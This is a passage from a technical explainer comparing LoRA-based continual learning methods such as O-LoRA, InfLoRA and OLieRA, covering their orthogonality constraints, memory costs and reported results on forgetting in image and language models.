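In O-LoRA, a task whose input is (1, 1) can easily end up with A₁ = (1, 0), because a trained A₁ may still point mostly in its random starting direction. In a layer of width 4096, eight random directions capture on average 8/4096, or 0.2%, of an input's squared length. InfLoRA would have used A₁ = (1, 1)/√2 for the first task. The second adapter, (1, −1)/√2, would then have been orthogonal to both the old input and the old adapter.

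### Updating the memory with DualGPM

After training on a task, the developer collects the layer's inputs again and extends M using Saha and colleagues' rule, adding just enough new directions to cover a share ε of the inputs' squared size. InfLoRA uses a variant of their method called dual gradient projection memory (DualGPM), which Liang and Li introduced in earlier work.

DualGPM saves space by storing whichever is smaller, the old subspace or its complement. While the old tasks use fewer than half of a layer's input directions, it stores M. Once they use more than half, it stores a matrix M⊥ whose columns span the unused directions, and removes directions from M⊥ after each task. Step 2 then becomes Ĥ = M⊥(M⊥)ᵀH, which gives the same result. DualGPM therefore never stores more than d_in/2 vectors per layer.

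The printed rule for shrinking M⊥ seems to contain a slip. It removes as many of the strongest new directions as possible while keeping the removed part below a share 1 − ε of the inputs' squared size. With ε = 0.98, a direction that carries 10% of the new inputs' squared size would exceed the 2% limit, so it would stay in M⊥, unprotected. To match the rule for extending M, the limit should apply to what remains in M⊥ after the removal.

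The share ε also changes over time. For task t out of T, Liang and Li set it to

εₜ = ε + (1 − ε)t/T

On ImageNet-R, an image dataset described below, they started from ε = 0.98. With 20 tasks, this gives 0.981 after the first task, 0.99 after the tenth and 0.999 after the nineteenth. The low starting value keeps early tasks from filling the memory, but it gives the least complete protection to the first task, which is followed by the most training. The formula also requires knowing the total number of tasks, T, in advance, so a developer who keeps customizing a model indefinitely would have to choose another schedule.

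### The evidence from images

Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on image classification, not on language. Their model was ViT-B/16, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches. ImageNet-R contains artistic renderings, such as paintings and sketches, of 200 kinds of object. They divided the 200 classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and trained a rank-10 adapter on the key and value matrices of every layer. To find out which part of the procedure matters, they replaced the choice of A with three simpler ones. The scores are accuracies in percent after the last task:

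| How A is chosen | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 72.49 | 67.38 | 56.17 |
| Strongest directions of the new inputs, ignoring old tasks | 67.01 | 57.91 | 40.73 |
| Random directions in the complement of the old subspace | 75.94 | 74.61 | 68.79 |
| InfLoRA: strongest new directions in the complement | 77.52 | 75.65 | 71.01 |

Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the old subspace. With 20 tasks, restricting random directions to the complement of that subspace raises the score by 12.6 points, and choosing useful directions within the complement adds another 2.2. With five tasks, the restriction adds only 3.5 points, so it helps more as the sequence grows.

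Choosing an adapter's directions from the new inputs alone works worse than choosing them at random. This is probably because images of different objects share their strongest directions, so an adapter built on those directions also responds strongly to old images, while a random adapter responds weakly to all of them. The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. Random directions in the complement did worst on the newest task, while the two versions that didn't take old tasks into account did much worse on earlier ones.

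For comparison, training on all classes together reached 81.14%, and training one ordinary adapter throughout the 20 tasks ended at 56.98%. InfLoRA also beat the prompt-based and adapter-based methods in the paper on ImageNet-R, by at least 3.7 points with 20 tasks. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, it scored 86.51% against 86.62% for the best of these methods, and it led only when Liang and Li restricted the adapters to the five lowest layers.

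While training on a task, Liang and Li computed the loss only over that task's classes, so new training did not directly lower the scores of old classes. This part of the setup doesn't carry over to language models because all tasks share the same output vocabulary, so there is no equivalent set of old classes to leave out.

### Tests on language models

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025). The paper introduces gates that control how much each adapter contributes, but it also reports results for InfLoRA and O-LoRA without gates. The tests used two orders of 15 tasks from SuperNI, which includes summarization, question answering and information extraction, and two orders of 15 text classification tasks. Adapters were applied to the query and value matrices, with rank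 4 on SuperNI and rank 8 on classification.

In the table below, the score is the average over all tasks after all training, using accuracy for classification and word overlap for the rest. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, so lower is better. It is at least as large as negated backward transfer, because a task's best score can come in a later round than its own.

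| Model and sequence | O-LoRA score | InfLoRA score | O-LoRA forgetting | InfLoRA forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, SuperNI, first order | 26.37 | 39.78 | 19.15 | 7.64 |
| T5-Large, SuperNI, second order | 32.83 | 39.57 | 11.99 | 8.93 |
| T5-Large, classification, first order | 70.98 | 75.15 | 3.69 | 4.19 |
| T5-Large, classification, second order | 71.21 | 75.79 | 4.03 | 3.47 |
| T5-XL, SuperNI, first order | 36.50 | 45.61 | 11.42 | 5.60 |
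| T5-XL, SuperNI, second order | 40.64 | 45.85 | 6.37 | 5.10 |
| T5-XL, classification, first order | 73.77 | 80.22 | 2.70 | 2.09 |
| T5-XL, classification, second order | 76.19 | 79.43 | 3.56 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, SuperNI, first order | 39.37 | 42.93 | 15.84 | 11.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, SuperNI, second order | 37.55 | 39.94 | 20.23 | 15.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, SuperNI, first order | 43.92 | 43.64 | 14.15 | 14.85 |
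| Llama-2-13B, SuperNI, second order | 40.05 | 45.74 | 19.53 | 10.61 |

InfLoRA scores higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons and has less forgetting in 10. It also trains fewer parameters because A stays fixed. At rank 4 on Llama-2-7B, it trains 1.05 million parameters per task, compared with 2.10 million for O-LoRA. Its score advantage is smaller and less consistent on the Llama models than on T5, and on Llama-2-13B it ranges from −0.3 to 5.7 points depending on task order.

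The same paper reports results on TRACE, the sequence of eight tasks described earlier. Llama-2-7B-Chat ended with an average of 47.67 and forgetting of 2.25 under InfLoRA, compared with 41.04 and 8.05 under O-LoRA. Replay reached 55.5 in the original TRACE experiments, although the training settings were different.

These are averages over three runs for the SuperNI and classification sequences, and most of the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. The same two researchers developed InfLoRA and ran the comparison, but they had little reason to favor either method because both were baselines for their newer one. The remaining forgetting is a more serious concern. InfLoRA still loses 11 to 15 points on Llama-2-7B, which would not happen if its new adapters gave zero on all old inputs, so some of those inputs must lie outside the stored subspace.

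### Old inputs outside the memory

Part of the explanation is that the memory leaves out some directions by design. With ε = 0.98, up to 2% of the inputs' squared size may lie outside it. For an input of length 1 with 2% of its squared size outside, the missing part has length √0.02, or about 0.14. The 2% limit is an average over the data, so an unusual example can have much more of its length outside. New adapters work entirely in the memory's complement, which also contains the missing parts of the old inputs.

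The sample can also be unrepresentative. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, warn that a limited number of sampled layer inputs may misrepresent the data of a large language model. Instead of collecting inputs, their method, GORP, builds its memory from Adam's running average of the gradients. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.9, however, that average depends mostly on the last ten or so training steps, so it is also a small sample. A developer can avoid sampling by passing the full dataset through the model and adding up hhᵀ for every input h. The sum has the same strongest directions as H, and its size stays d_in × d_in however many inputs there are.

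Even a complete memory describes the inputs only as they were when the developer recorded them. For the old input h = (1, 1), the safe adapter A₂ = (1, −1)/√2 gives A₂h = 0. If changes in lower layers turn h into (1, 0.8), then A₂h = 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14, and the adapter responds to the old example. If every layer's memory were exact and nothing else in the model changed, the layer-by-layer argument would rule out such drift. With truncated memories, the first layer's output changes slightly, so the second layer receives an input that its memory may not cover, and the error can grow in later layers.

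Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, separates the two effects. Let hᵢ and Wᵢ be a layer's input and weights just after task i, and hₜ and Wₜ the same after task t. The change in the layer's output is

Wₜhₜ − Wᵢhᵢ = (Wₜ − Wᵢ)hᵢ + Wₜ(hₜ − hᵢ)

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old input, and InfLoRA is designed to make it zero. The second is the effect of input drift, which passes through all of the layer's weights. In the example, the 0.14 is only the new adapter's response. The shift from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8) also changes the output through the pre-trained weights and the first adapter.

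Wu measured drift in a Qwen model with 48 layers and 125 billion parameters in its main network. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. One version trained a single adapter throughout, another trained a new adapter for each language and merged it afterwards, and a third trained only a lookup table that feeds into the second layer. For inputs from each earlier language, Wu compared the vectors entering the output layer just after the model had learned that language with those after it had learned all seven. The vectors had moved by an average of 38% of their size with the single adapter, 30% with merged adapters and 39% with the lookup table.

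The lookup table version shows most clearly that activations can change even when weights are frozen. No layer's own weights changed in that version, yet drift on old inputs had reached 19% by layer 5 and 31% by layer 9. Strict protection in InfLoRA's upper layers is therefore of limited use if the outputs of the lower layers change.

Drift also correlated with forgetting. Across 18 combinations of language and training method, the rank correlation between drift on a language's inputs and the rise in its loss was 0.85, and in a similar experiment on Llama-3-8B, 0.71. Some correlation is expected because the output layer is frozen, so any change in the predictions must come from a change in these vectors. The main results come from one run with one order of languages. Wu tested neither InfLoRA nor O-LoRA, so it is still unknown how much drift remains under their constraints in a large language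 model.

There is a direct measurement for images. Liu and Chang (2025), in *LoRA Subtraction for Drift-Resistant Space in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tracked how far the average features of the first task's classes moved over 25 tasks on ImageNet-R. Under InfLoRA they kept moving away from their original position, which Liu and Chang blame on outdated stored statistics. Their alternative subtracts the old adapters from the pre-trained weights, runs the new task's data through the result, and restricts training to the strongest input directions it finds. It needs no stored input directions, although it does keep an average feature vector for each old class. Final accuracies in their reruns were:

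| Dataset and method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, InfLoRA | 74.95 | 71.46 | 69.09 | 60.49 |
| ImageNet-R, LoRA subtraction | 74.74 | 74.80 | 74.19 | 72.12 |
| CIFAR-100, InfLoRA | 86.44 | 82.19 | 77.51 | 56.65 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA subtraction | 89.14 | 88.69 | 88.39 | 87.29 |

InfLoRA clearly does worse on long sequences, but outdated statistics are only part of the reason. Backward transfer in the 25-task runs separates forgetting from poor initial learning. On ImageNet-R it was −7.56 for InfLoRA and −3.90 for LoRA subtraction, so forgetting explains about two thirds of the 5.1-point gap in final accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the values were close, at −3.70 and −3.38, but final accuracy differed by 10.9 points. Nearly all of that gap must have arisen because InfLoRA learned new tasks less well, either because it had too few useful directions left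 or because it could not distinguish new classes from old ones. LoRA subtraction also has an extra loss term that pushes new classes away from old ones, which may account for some of the difference.

### Memory and room for new tasks

The memory takes more space than the adapters. In a model with 32 layers of width 4096, DualGPM stores at most 2048 vectors of 4096 numbers per layer. The query and value matrices receive the same input and can share one memory, so the total is at most 268 million numbers, or 537 megabytes at two bytes each. O-LoRA's copies of old factors would reach that size after 128 tasks at rank 8. Liang and Li's count of added parameters, which stays constant as tasks arrive, includes only the current adapter, not the memory.

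InfLoRA also needs two extra passes over the data, one before training to choose A and one afterwards to update M. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, they increase training compute by about two thirds for one epoch (one pass over the data), but by less than 1% for 100 epochs.

The number of directions sets a harder limit. Strictly separate adapters of rank r need r new directions each, so a layer can hold at most d_in/r of them, or 512 when d_in = 4096 and r = 8. InfLoRA will usually run out much sooner, because it reserves all the directions that a task's inputs use, not just the eight that the adapter uses. If each task added 100 new directions to the memory, only 96 would be left after 40 tasks. Once none are left, Ĥ is zero and the method cannot build A.

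Allowing a little overlap does not remove the problem. Wu cites a bound, due to the information theorist Lloyd Welch, on how well m unit vectors can avoid each other in q dimensions. When m is larger than q, the average squared dot product between two of them is at least

(m − q)/(q(m − 1))

Suppose a developer trains 1,024 adapters of rank 8 in a layer of width 4096, twice as many as fit without overlapping. With m = 8,192 and q = 4,096, the bound is only 1/8,191, or about 0.0001. But each direction has 8,191 others to overlap with, so its squared overlaps add up to at least 1 on average, the same total as if it coincided with one other direction and overlapped with no others.

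A layer can also run short of useful directions long before it runs out of free dimensions. Liang and Li report that the complement kept well above zero dimensions in every layer throughout their image experiments. However, old inputs hardly used these free directions, and a similar new task may hardly use them either. The 2025 paper acknowledges that such constraints can accumulate and hinder the learning of new tasks. In Liang and Li's image tests, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased ε, so the most complete memory did not give the best accuracy.

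## Deciding how strict the separation should be

O-LoRA and InfLoRA both reserve directions for earlier tasks. A new adapter that avoids these directions interferes less with old behavior but cannot build on them. Suppose a developer trains a model on film reviews and then on product reviews. Both tasks probably depend on the same features, such as praise and complaint. A strict constraint on inputs stops the new adapter from responding to features the old one already uses.

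The old adapter stays active, so the model keeps what it contributes. But if the old adapter makes the answer "good" more likely when the input contains praise, and the correct answer in the new task is "positive", the new adapter has to produce a different output for the same input direction. An input-side constraint prevents this, but an output-side constraint allows it as long as the two output directions are orthogonal.

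### How much of an update the constraint removes

Liu and colleagues call this conflict the orthogonality dilemma and measure it with an overlap fraction, ρ. Let ΔW* be the update that training on task t would produce without any constraint, and let P be the projection onto the span of the rows of all earlier input matrices. Then

ρ = ‖ΔW*P‖² / ‖ΔW*‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, or the update's energy. The parts ΔW*P and ΔW*(I − P) have orthogonal rows, so their energies add up to the total:

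‖ΔW*‖² = ‖ΔW*P‖² + ‖ΔW*(I − P)‖²

Under strict orthogonality, AᵢAₜᵀ = 0 for every earlier task i, so the new update ΔW has no part in the old span. Its squared distance from the unconstrained update is

‖ΔW* − ΔW‖² = ‖ΔW*P‖² + ‖ΔW*(I − P) − ΔW‖²

Only the last term depends on ΔW, and it is zero when ΔW = ΔW*(I − P). This is the closest update the constraint allows, and it lacks exactly a fraction ρ of the original energy. For example, if the only old row is (1, 0, 0) and the unconstrained update has the single row (1, 2, 2), the total energy is 9, of which 1 lies along the old direction. The closest allowed update is (0, 2, 2), and ρ is 1/9, or about 11%.

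Only an experiment can show how much accuracy is lost when the constraint removes part of an update's energy. The share of energy removed does not measure how useful that part was, and constrained training may not end at the closest allowed update, because it can make a larger change in the directions that remain.

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large on DBpedia, Amazon, Yahoo and AG News in sequence, once with O-LoRA's penalty (λ₁ = 0.5) and once without it (λ₁ = 0). Both runs used rank-10 adapters and the same data, schedule and random seed. The penalty cut ρ from 5.05–5.63% to 0.47–0.64%, but it also reduced transfer. The model's average score on each next task, measured before training on that task, was 49.45% without the penalty and 43.70% with it.

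Some overlap would occur by chance. T5-large has a width of 1024, so one earlier rank-10 adapter covers 10/1024, or about 1%, of the input directions. A random update would have an expected ρ of 1.0% on the second task, 2.0% on the third and 2.9% on the fourth. The unpenalized updates overlapped more than that on every task, so the tasks share some directions. The penalized updates overlapped less than random ones would.

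The drop in transfer is large for a constraint that removes about 5% of the energy. The shared directions may be unusually useful, but the penalty may also have changed training in other ways, for instance by shrinking the new input matrix. Penalizing overlap with the same number of random directions would help separate these explanations. The averages cover only three next tasks and one seed.

This kind of transfer gives the model a head start on the next task, which matters less once the model trains on that task. On the same four datasets, the penalty raised T5-large's final average accuracy by more than nine points, as reported earlier, so reduced forgetting outweighed the lost head start.

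### When the penalty helps

A small example shows how the benefit depends on the tasks. Let each of two tasks have one input, x₁ and x₂, both of length one and at an angle θ. A layer with a single output has weights w, which start at zero, and some weights v solve both tasks. Training on the first task gives w = (x₁ · v)x₁. The remaining error on x₂ is then sin θ (n · v), where n is the unit vector orthogonal to x₁ in the plane of the two inputs. Ordinary training on x₂ corrects this error by moving w along x₂, which changes the output on x₁ by

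sin θ cos θ (n · v)

This interference is zero at 0°, where training on the first task has already taught the model the second, and at 90°, where the tasks do not interact. It is largest at 45°. If the tasks conflict, so that the same input needs two different answers, interference is largest at 0° instead. Separation can therefore help most when tasks partly overlap or contradict each other.

The example also shows why ρ can overstate how much orthogonality hinders learning the second task. If the first adapter's row lies along x₁, then ρ = cos²θ, or 25% at 60°. But an update along n alone solves the second task without disturbing the first, and it needs to be only 1/sin 60° ≈ 1.15 times as long as the unconstrained update. At 10° it would have to be 5.8 times as long, and a short training run might not reach that length.

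In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) found that O-LoRA made almost no difference to forgetting in one experiment. Steele divided the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained rank-8 adapters on ViT-Base, an image transformer, with five random seeds. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with ordinary LoRA. The p-value was 0.73, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the methods were equally good. Steele attributes the result to the tasks already being well separated, with an average angle of about 60° between their gradient subspaces.

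That explanation is incomplete. An angle of 60° still leaves an overlap of cos²60° = 25% between the closest directions, and O-LoRA hardly changed the angle, from 1.05 to 1.06 radians. The penalty acts on the adapters and evidently did not separate the gradients here, so the experiment gives little evidence about what more separation would have achieved. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 points less forgetting with O-LoRA to 3.3 points more. Less forgetting was possible, because LoRA with an EWC penalty brought it down to 9.0%.

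Steele also fits a general law for forgetting, F:

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

Here θ is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's gradient subspace and any direction in the other's. On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, the fit gave α = 1.93 and β = −0.07, with a correlation of 0.994. Since α is positive, forgetting rises with the angle, from about 0.41 at 30° to 1.86 at 90°, whereas orthogonal methods assume that it falls.

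Steele attributes the sign to diverse tasks also being harder and more easily forgotten. That could be true of real datasets, but it is less convincing for synthetic tasks, where the experimenter sets the angles directly. The proof does not support the sign either. It first bounds forgetting by a term proportional to cos θ, which shrinks as the subspaces separate, then replaces that term with one proportional to 1 − cos²θ, which grows. The second bound does not follow from the first, so the law depends entirely on the fit.

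The real data do not settle whether greater separation goes with less forgetting or more. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, the correlation between separation and forgetting was −0.507, so more separated tasks tended to be forgotten less. A layer-by-layer analysis gave a correlation of +0.525, and the correlation was positive in six of seven layers. Steele had only eight to ten task pairs, and notes that a correlation of 0.5 among eight pairs is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9.

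These results are a weak guide to instruction tuning. Steele's language experiments covered five tasks and used RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text rather than writing answers. They compared ranks but did not include O-LoRA. Instruction-tuned models answer all tasks in one vocabulary and often with similar prompts, so the angles between their tasks may be smaller. Steele also expects this, and so expects orthogonal methods to help more in instruction tuning, but did not measure the angles between instruction tasks.

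Direct evidence from a language model favors the penalty. Wan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Adaptive Adapter Tuning in Orthogonal Subspaces for Continual Learning in LLMs*, tracked T5-large's accuracy across the same four-task sequence. Without the penalty, accuracy on Amazon reviews fell almost to zero over the next two tasks, while with it the largest loss on any task was 14%, also on Amazon. The model learned each new task faster without the penalty, but its final score on that task was not much higher.

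The orthogonality penalty did little in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, where adapters trained without it overlapped about as much as random ones. It helped a lot on T5-large, where the adapters overlapped more. These are too few studies to establish a rule, but measuring the overlap at λ₁ = 0 takes little compute and shows whether there is any overlap for the penalty to remove.

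### Separating individual weights: N-LoRA and ELLA

N-LoRA, which Yang, Ning and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces orthogonal directions with a condition on individual weights. As Cao and Wu describe it, two updates are free of collisions if no entry is nonzero in both:

ΔW₁[a, b] · ΔW₂[a, b] = 0 for every row a and column b

To reduce how often updates change the same weights, N-LoRA adds λ‖ΔWₜ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the new update's entries, to the loss. This pushes many entries toward zero. The penalty does not include the earlier adapters, so the method relies on sparse updates rarely overlapping. If two updates each change a random 20% of the weights, they overlap on about 4% of all weights.

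Cao and Wu call this condition stronger than orthogonality, but it is really a different one. The following pairs of 2 × 2 updates, written row by row, show how they differ:

| Old update | New update | Orthogonal inputs? | Orthogonal outputs? | Free of collisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, −1), (0, 0) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | no | no | yes |

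In the last pair, the two updates change different weights, but both use all the input and output directions. The new update still changes the second output by 1 for an old input (1, 0).

The sum of absolute values also favors small updates, so N-LoRA may reduce forgetting partly by learning less. Cao and Wu estimated how strongly new updates disturb weights that matter to an earlier task, using

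E = Σᵢ Fᵢ(Δθᵢ)²

where Δθᵢ is the change in parameter i and Fᵢ, its Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the old task's predictions are to that parameter. E was between 0.09 and 0.42 for O-LoRA and around 10⁻¹⁰ for N-LoRA. Such a tiny value could mean that N-LoRA avoids important weights, or that it hardly changes any weights.

Liu and colleagues' reruns on Llama-2-7B suggest that smaller updates at least partly explain why N-LoRA forgets less than O-LoRA. On the eight TRACE tasks, N-LoRA had a backward transfer of −1.6, compared with −3.6 for O-LoRA, but their final averages were almost equal. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence, so N-LoRA must have scored about two points lower than O-LoRA, on average, just after training on each task.

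Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELLA*, make the separation depend on how much earlier tasks changed each weight. Their method adds up all earlier updates, W_past = Σ_{i<t} ΔWᵢ, and penalizes

λ‖ΔWₜ ⊙ W_past‖²

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If earlier tasks changed one weight by 0.1 in total and another by 0.01, the same new change costs 100 times more on the first. The penalty is zero only if the new update avoids every entry where W_past is nonzero, so ELLA amounts to a soft version of the collision condition. It also resembles EWC, with the size of past changes in place of Fisher information.

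Das Biswas and colleagues say their method leaves low-magnitude directions free for reuse because those directions hold general linguistic patterns. However, the formula protects individual weights, not directions. It can also miss heavily used weights. If one task raised a weight by 0.1 and another lowered it by 0.1, W_past is zero for that weight and the penalty doesn't protect it.

In the paper's own test on T5-large, fewer batches from earlier tasks showed large increases in loss with the penalty than without it (λ = 0). Average accuracy rose from 74.5 at rank 2 to 79.9 at rank 8, then fell to 77.1 at rank 16, which the paper attributes to overfitting. These tests show that the penalty protects old tasks, but not that low-magnitude weights carry reusable knowledge, since the paper does not report forward transfer.

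Das Biswas and colleagues report a storage figure of 4.19 megabytes for ELLA, which is the size of a single 1024 × 1024 matrix at four bytes per number. But if every query and value matrix in T5-large has an adapter, there are 144 matrices of that size, and storing W_past for all of them would take about 600 megabytes. A developer could recover W_past by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, but would then need to keep the original weights.

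*SLoRA* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even minor changes can interfere with earlier tasks. In an experiment with two tasks, removing the less important components of the second task's update improved performance on the first. The method filters out such components by comparing the update with the base model, without a penalty during training. The paper reports up to 12% higher final accuracy and 29% less forgetting. ELLA leaves an update free wherever past changes were small, but some of the changes it allows there may be noise.

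Past use can also be measured by how often a component was active. In *Decomposing and Composing*, Fa, Duan and colleagues (2026) treat one adapter for a vision-language model as a pool of rank-1 components and count how often inputs select each one. They penalize later tasks only for overlap with the most frequently selected components. They exempt the rest because, they argue, a strong orthogonality penalty can harm learning of the main task.

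### Relaxing the penalty for related tasks: ASO-LoRA

ELLA treats all past changes alike, whichever task made them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing*, instead weaken O-LoRA's penalty for earlier tasks that resemble the new one. In the notation used here, and with A on the input side as in the paper's diagram, the penalty of their method, ASO-LoRA, is

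λ Σ_{i<t} (1 − sᵢ)² ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖²

where sᵢ is the similarity between earlier task i and the new task. The square makes the relaxation stronger than it may seem. A similarity of 0.5 cuts the penalty to a quarter and a similarity of 0.8 cuts it to 4%.

To compute sᵢ, the method takes data from the new task and measures how much each neuron in the feed-forward layers contributes to the correct answer. It raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the gradient of the answer's probability along the way. It does this once with the old adapter attached to the base model and once with the new adapter. The similarity sᵢ is the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. The method needs no old data, but the developer has to keep every adapter separately. A new adapter starts with no effect, so a similarity computed early in training mostly shows how far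 the old adapter departs from the base model.

Setting every sᵢ to zero gives O-LoRA, so the comparison with O-LoRA also serves as the ablation. On T5-large, average accuracy over three orders of four tasks rose from 75.3 with O-LoRA to 77.0 with ASO-LoRA. Almost all of this gain came from Amazon in the third order, where accuracy was 55.1 with ASO-LoRA and 33.3 with O-LoRA, although O-LoRA reached 56.4 in both other orders. In the second order, ASO-LoRA did slightly worse overall because its accuracy on the first task, DBpedia, was 91.3, compared with 96.8 for O-LoRA. On a sequence of 15 tasks, ASO-LoRA showed less forgetting than O-LoRA at most stages but more at the last two. Relaxing the penalty can therefore bring back some of the interference it was meant to prevent.

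Liu and colleagues tested reuse more specifically by starting new adapters from weights shared within the same family of tasks. This raised the average on 15 tasks by 2.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from CB, which rose by 34.1 points. CB is a very small dataset, with only a handful of training steps, and covers the same task as the much larger MNLI. Without CB and COPA, another tiny dataset, the gain was 0.08 points. In this setting, reuse mattered when a new task had little data and the model had already trained on a closely related task.

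A developer can also reserve some capacity for sharing and some for separation. *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method with two fixed input matrices. One covers the strongest input directions across all tasks, and the other those with the highest ratio of new-task energy to old-task energy. For example, a direction with energy 10 on the new task and 5 on old tasks has a ratio of 2, while one with energies of 2 and 0.1 has a ratio of 20 and takes priority. InfLoRA instead rules out old directions first, then picks the strongest of what remains.

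*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) goes further and uses one subspace for all tasks, with separate coefficients for each task that are recalculated as the subspace changes. In a test of RoBERTa-base on six language-understanding tasks, the score on CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability, rose from 56.00 to 59.81 after later training. The average score across the six tasks was 83.44, compared with 83.43 for six separate adapters. Overlap between subspaces is therefore not harmful in itself when tasks keep their own coefficients. O-LoRA has to be stricter because it applies all its adapters to every input.

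### Giving each task its own rank: OA-Adapter

Strictness also depends on how many directions each task reserves. Wan and colleagues' method, OA-Adapter, learns this number during training. It inserts a small module with its own skip connection instead of updating a weight matrix directly. For an input h, the module computes

h + BΓAh

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with one entry γⱼ for each direction. These entries depend on trainable numbers gⱼ and a trainable threshold τ:

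γⱼ = sign(gⱼ) · max(|gⱼ| − τ, 0)

For g = (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) and τ = 0.10, γ = (0.20, 0, 0.02), so the second direction is off. While it is off, g₂ gets no gradient from the task loss, so with a fixed threshold the direction would stay off. If training lowers τ to 0.04, γ₂ becomes −0.01 and the direction turns back on.

The orthogonality penalty is on the output side and includes the old masks:

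λ Σ_{i<t} ‖(BᵢΓᵢ)ᵀBₜ‖²

A direction that an old task turned off therefore reserves nothing. One that it used weakly has only a weak effect on the penalty.

On T5-large, OA-Adapter kept an average of 9.95 of the 16 directions available per module. Wan and colleagues report that it uses 58.5% fewer parameters than O-LoRA at rank 16, but having fewer directions explains a reduction of only 38%. The rest must come from where the adapters are placed, since the parameter counts imply that OA-Adapter uses 96 modules, while O-LoRA adapts 144 matrices.

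The learned threshold did better than a fixed one at all three starting values, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. Fixed thresholds scored 71.3 to 72.9. An otherwise similar adapter with the orthogonality penalty but no mask scored 73.3, so turning directions off permanently seems to hurt performance. Wan and colleagues also found that the first task used fewer directions than later ones, and suggest later tasks need more room because they must also preserve earlier knowledge.

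Raising the rank does not necessarily ease the constraint. When Liu and colleagues raised O-LoRA's rank from 8 to 10, its average score fell by only 0.1 points across four tasks and rose by only 0.2 across fifteen. Outside instruction tuning, Steele found that the gradients of rank-16 adapters had an effective rank of only about 1.3. If this holds more widely, many of the directions reserved for a task contribute little to it.

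### Scaling weights instead of adding to them: OLieRA

Cao and Wu change the form of the update itself. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each weight by a factor close to one:

W ⊙ exp(BA) ≈ W + W ⊙ (BA)

where exp acts on each entry separately. An entry of 0.1 in BA raises a weight of 0.50 to about 0.553 and a weight of 0.01 to about 0.011. An ordinary LoRA update would raise them to 0.60 and 0.11. Multiplication keeps every weight's sign and changes small weights very little, which Cao and Wu argue preserves the structure of the pre-trained model.

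OLieRA's penalty, the size of exp(ΔWᵢ)exp(ΔWⱼ)ᵀ, is harder to justify. For small updates, the entry of this product in row a and column b is approximately

d_in + Σₖ ΔWᵢ[a, k] + Σₖ ΔWⱼ[b, k] + Σₖ ΔWᵢ[a, k] ΔWⱼ[b, k]

Only the last sum measures orthogonality. The two before it are larger when the updates are small, and minimizing them pushes the entries of the new update below zero. The formula as printed therefore mainly favors shrinking the model's weights.

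The multiplicative form also breaks InfLoRA's guarantee, because making an update orthogonal to old inputs no longer prevents interference. For example, an adapter whose update has the single row (1, −1) gives zero on the old input (1, 1). If the weights in that row are (2, 1), the multiplicative change is (2, −1), which gives 1 on the same input.

In Cao and Wu's ablation, replacing the multiplicative update with ordinary addition lowered average accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on task order. More exact approximations of the exponential improved on the simple form W + W ⊙ (BA) by at most about half a point, so most of the benefit comes from scaling changes by the existing weights. The paper does not include a run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes.

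OLieRA scored 9 to 16 times higher than O-LoRA on measure E but had higher average accuracy. Cao and Wu interpret this as controlled sharing between tasks. The result at least shows that disturbing sensitive weights less does not guarantee better overall performance.

### How much the refinements add

The papers' comparisons on T5-large suggest which choices matter most. Each row below shows average accuracy over the three four-task orders with and without one component. Training settings differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

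| Method | Component | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| OA-Adapter | Orthogonality penalty, no mask | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| OA-Adapter | Learned number of directions | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| ASO-LoRA | Weaker penalty for related tasks | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| OLieRA | Multiplicative updates | 77.2 | 79.6 |

Adding a penalty made a difference of 16 points, while each refinement added about two or three. A plain penalty with a well-chosen weight is a reasonable starting point for developers working with similar tasks.

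### Signs of a poor setting

The clearest sign that a constraint is too strict is poor performance on a new task immediately after training on it. To check for this, the developer can train a second adapter without the penalty, using the same starting model and data, and compare the scores. This test needs no data from earlier tasks. The comparison should wait until training ends, because Wan and colleagues' runs without the penalty were ahead early on but finished only slightly higher. A gap that widens from task to task suggests that few useful directions remain.

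If all adapters have rank r and the earlier ones span different directions, the overlap expected by chance on task t is about r(t − 1)/d_in. At rank 8 and width 4096, that is 1.8% on the tenth task. If the measured overlap is well below this level and the model learns new tasks poorly, a smaller λ₁ is worth trying, especially when the new dataset is small and resembles an earlier one.

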